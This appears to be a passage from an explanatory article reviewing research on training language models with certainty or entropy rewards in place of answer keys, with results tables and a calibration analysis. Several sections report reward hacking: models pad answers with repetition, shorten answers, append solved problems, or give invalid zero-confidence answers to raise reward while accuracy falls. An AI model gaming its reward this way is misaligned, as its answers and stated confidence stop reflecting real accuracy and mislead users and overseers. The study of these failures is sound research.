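Zhao and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows the results for a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

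| Test | Before training | Trained with answer key | Trained with self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding the model for certainty worked almost as well on maths as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and better on programming, although the model had trained only on maths. A model half the size went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had started out writing repetitive nonsense in response to the test's chat format, so much of the gain probably came from learning to respond properly.

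In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 maths problems without answers. They rewarded it for negative entropy, meaning greater certainty in its own outputs. Its average score on five maths tests rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, while two methods that used answer keys reached 42.1% and 43.9%. On two programming tests, the average rose from 22.3% to 27.0%. RENT, another method published in May 2025, also rewards low entropy, and its developers reported gains on maths and science tests with Qwen and Mistral models.

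Agarwal and colleagues stopped each training run early, based on results from a separate validation set. If they scored those results by counting correct answers, as developers usually do, they still relied on an answer key to decide when to stop. They found smaller gains in maths with a Llama model, and no gains when they asked a Qwen model to reason about individual people's values, a task where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

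### Where the early gains come from

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten training steps on one problem with no answer supplied, so the model can hardly have learned much new mathematics. The researchers built their own model from text they had carefully cleared of test material, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the gains. They found that the training makes already likely tokens even more likely.

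Some of the gain is just better formatting. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted one model's answers to MATH500 by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format.

| Training steps | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

After 20 steps, the model got 28 more answers both right and properly formatted, but it solved no more problems than before. After 40 steps, it solved 30 fewer than at the start. (The paper's summary gives 235 correct answers at step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 correct and 235 wrong.)

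### Decline with longer training

Zhang and colleagues followed several models for 80 steps. The table shows their MATH500 scores when the reward was self-certainty.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The second model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had little to gain from better formatting and got worse from the start. The third had trained on a lot of maths and kept improving. Zhang and colleagues think its knowledge kept it from becoming sure of wrong answers.

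Whether scores decline can also depend on the test. With an entropy reward, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025 competition. Each AIME problem is worth almost four percentage points, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

As training continued, most models used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. Early in training, this can help. When asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, an untrained model found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps, the model gave the right answer promptly. After 80, it added up the x terms wrongly and confidently answered −5x + 3. Substituting x = 1, as the untrained model had done, would have exposed the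 mistake.

The newest results suggest that better settings mostly delay the decline. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five certainty rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. In a comparison of an agreement reward with an answer key, the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing.

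How a model fails depends on the reward formula. One of the five rewards was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. The entropy rewards use the average entropy per token, which a model can lower by padding its answer, and models trained with these rewards began to repeat themselves. For example, if 10 tokens have 2 bits of entropy each, adding 90 repeated tokens with no entropy lowers the average from 2 bits to 0.2. Models rewarded for self-certainty or agreement failed more gradually.

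Zhao and colleagues had seen a model inflate its reward in a similar way when an unchanged copy of the original model computed the reward. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its average certainty while its accuracy collapsed. They did not see this when the model in training computed its own reward, and concluded that this method prevents the problem. However, Zhang and colleagues also defined self-certainty using the current model, and two of the three models in the table above still declined.

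*Two is better than one* (2026) combines agreement with self-certainty and adds a rule that protects the few tokens where most of the entropy is lost. This substantially delays the late collapse. The model's existing ability may matter more than such changes to the method. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) compared weak, moderate and strong models and found that how well a model grasped logic before training largely determined whether training stayed stable. The largest models in these training experiments had only about 14 billion parameters, so much stronger models might train for longer before collapsing.

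### How a wrong answer becomes certain

He and colleagues proved where training with an agreement reward leads. Suppose the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, and a penalty of weight β discourages the model from moving far from its previous version. If each round of training ran to completion, then

new odds of the most common answer = e^(1/β) × old odds

As long as the same answer stays the most common, its probability approaches 100%. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2, a wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct answer at 35%.

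| Round | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

Each round of real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the correct answer had started at 40%, it would have become almost certain instead. So the training helps when the model's most probable answers are usually correct.

The example also shows why the loss of variety matters. Before training, ten attempts by the model would have a 99% chance of including the correct answer. After five rounds, the chance is about 23%. This drop is serious in programming, where a user can test ten attempts and keep the one that works.

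He and colleagues checked this pattern by training a model separately on each of 25 maths problems. On 22 of them, the model became surer of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the other three and from right to wrong on one.

But when He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its most rewarded answers were mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. Collapse was also less likely with small sets of problems. The researchers therefore think certainty rewards are useful for brief training on a specific task, but not for improving models indefinitely.

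### Learning more or just becoming sure

All these failures occur because a certainty reward is the same whether a model becomes less uncertain by learning more or by becoming sure without good reason. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1931 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1932, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Finding a reliable record of the date would reduce the entropy to 0. Always answering 1931, without any new evidence, would also reduce it to 0 and earn the same reward.

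Maths suits the method fairly well because the answer follows from the question. A model can become justifiably more certain by working through the problem carefully, which probably explains some of the real gains. But careful work can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the date a bridge opened.

He et al. see more promise in rewards that come from outside the model. A computer can run a program to test whether it works, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof. The results of these checks don't depend on how confident the model is.

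### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another solution is to ask the model how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about that. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.7. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term is what de Berker and colleagues call irreducible uncertainty. The model can shrink it only by making its answers more reliably right or more reliably wrong.

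| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected squared error | Entropy of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 70% | 1 | 0.30 | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

A model that is right 70% of the time scores better under squared error by stating a confidence of 0.7 than by stating 1. A reward for certainty is highest when the model states 1, and it gives this overconfident model the same score as a model that is always right.

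Squared error is not enough by itself, because a model could deliberately give a nonsensical answer, state a confidence of 0 and make no error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore combines it with a reward for correct answers:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − squared error

A calibrated model with probability p of being right then receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so raising p always increases its reward.

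The researchers also tried a logarithmic score, which replaces the squared error with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. In a toy task, a model had to predict which of several options would come next. With squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. A calibrated model that is right 34.4% of the time gets an average reward of 0.12 with squared error but −0.30 with the logarithmic score. A deliberately invalid answer gets 0 with either, so it is the better choice only with the logarithmic score.

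Both versions need an answer key to check whether the model was right, so they lose the main advantage of certainty rewards, which is being usable without known answers.

### Uncertainty about words, not about the world

Certainty rewards for language models penalise uncertainty about what the model will write, whereas the surprise-minimising agents were rewarded for keeping their surroundings in familiar states. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is higher when the model might write many different things next. A model can be almost certain to write that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, even though whether it will rain is then as uncertain as it could be.

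These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how an agent with Hyvärinen's penalty for unpredictable surroundings would behave. The language models answered separate questions during training, so they had no unpredictable places to avoid, no dark room to hide in and no people to make more predictable. The results are more relevant to Candia-Rivera's warning, because the models received more reward as they became less accurate.

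The penalty also differs from what most of the experiments on people and animals tried to measure. A rat waiting for a shock is uncertain about what will happen to it, whereas these models were uncertain only about what to write. The closest human equivalent is being undecided about an answer, and people can be undecided without expecting anything bad to happen.
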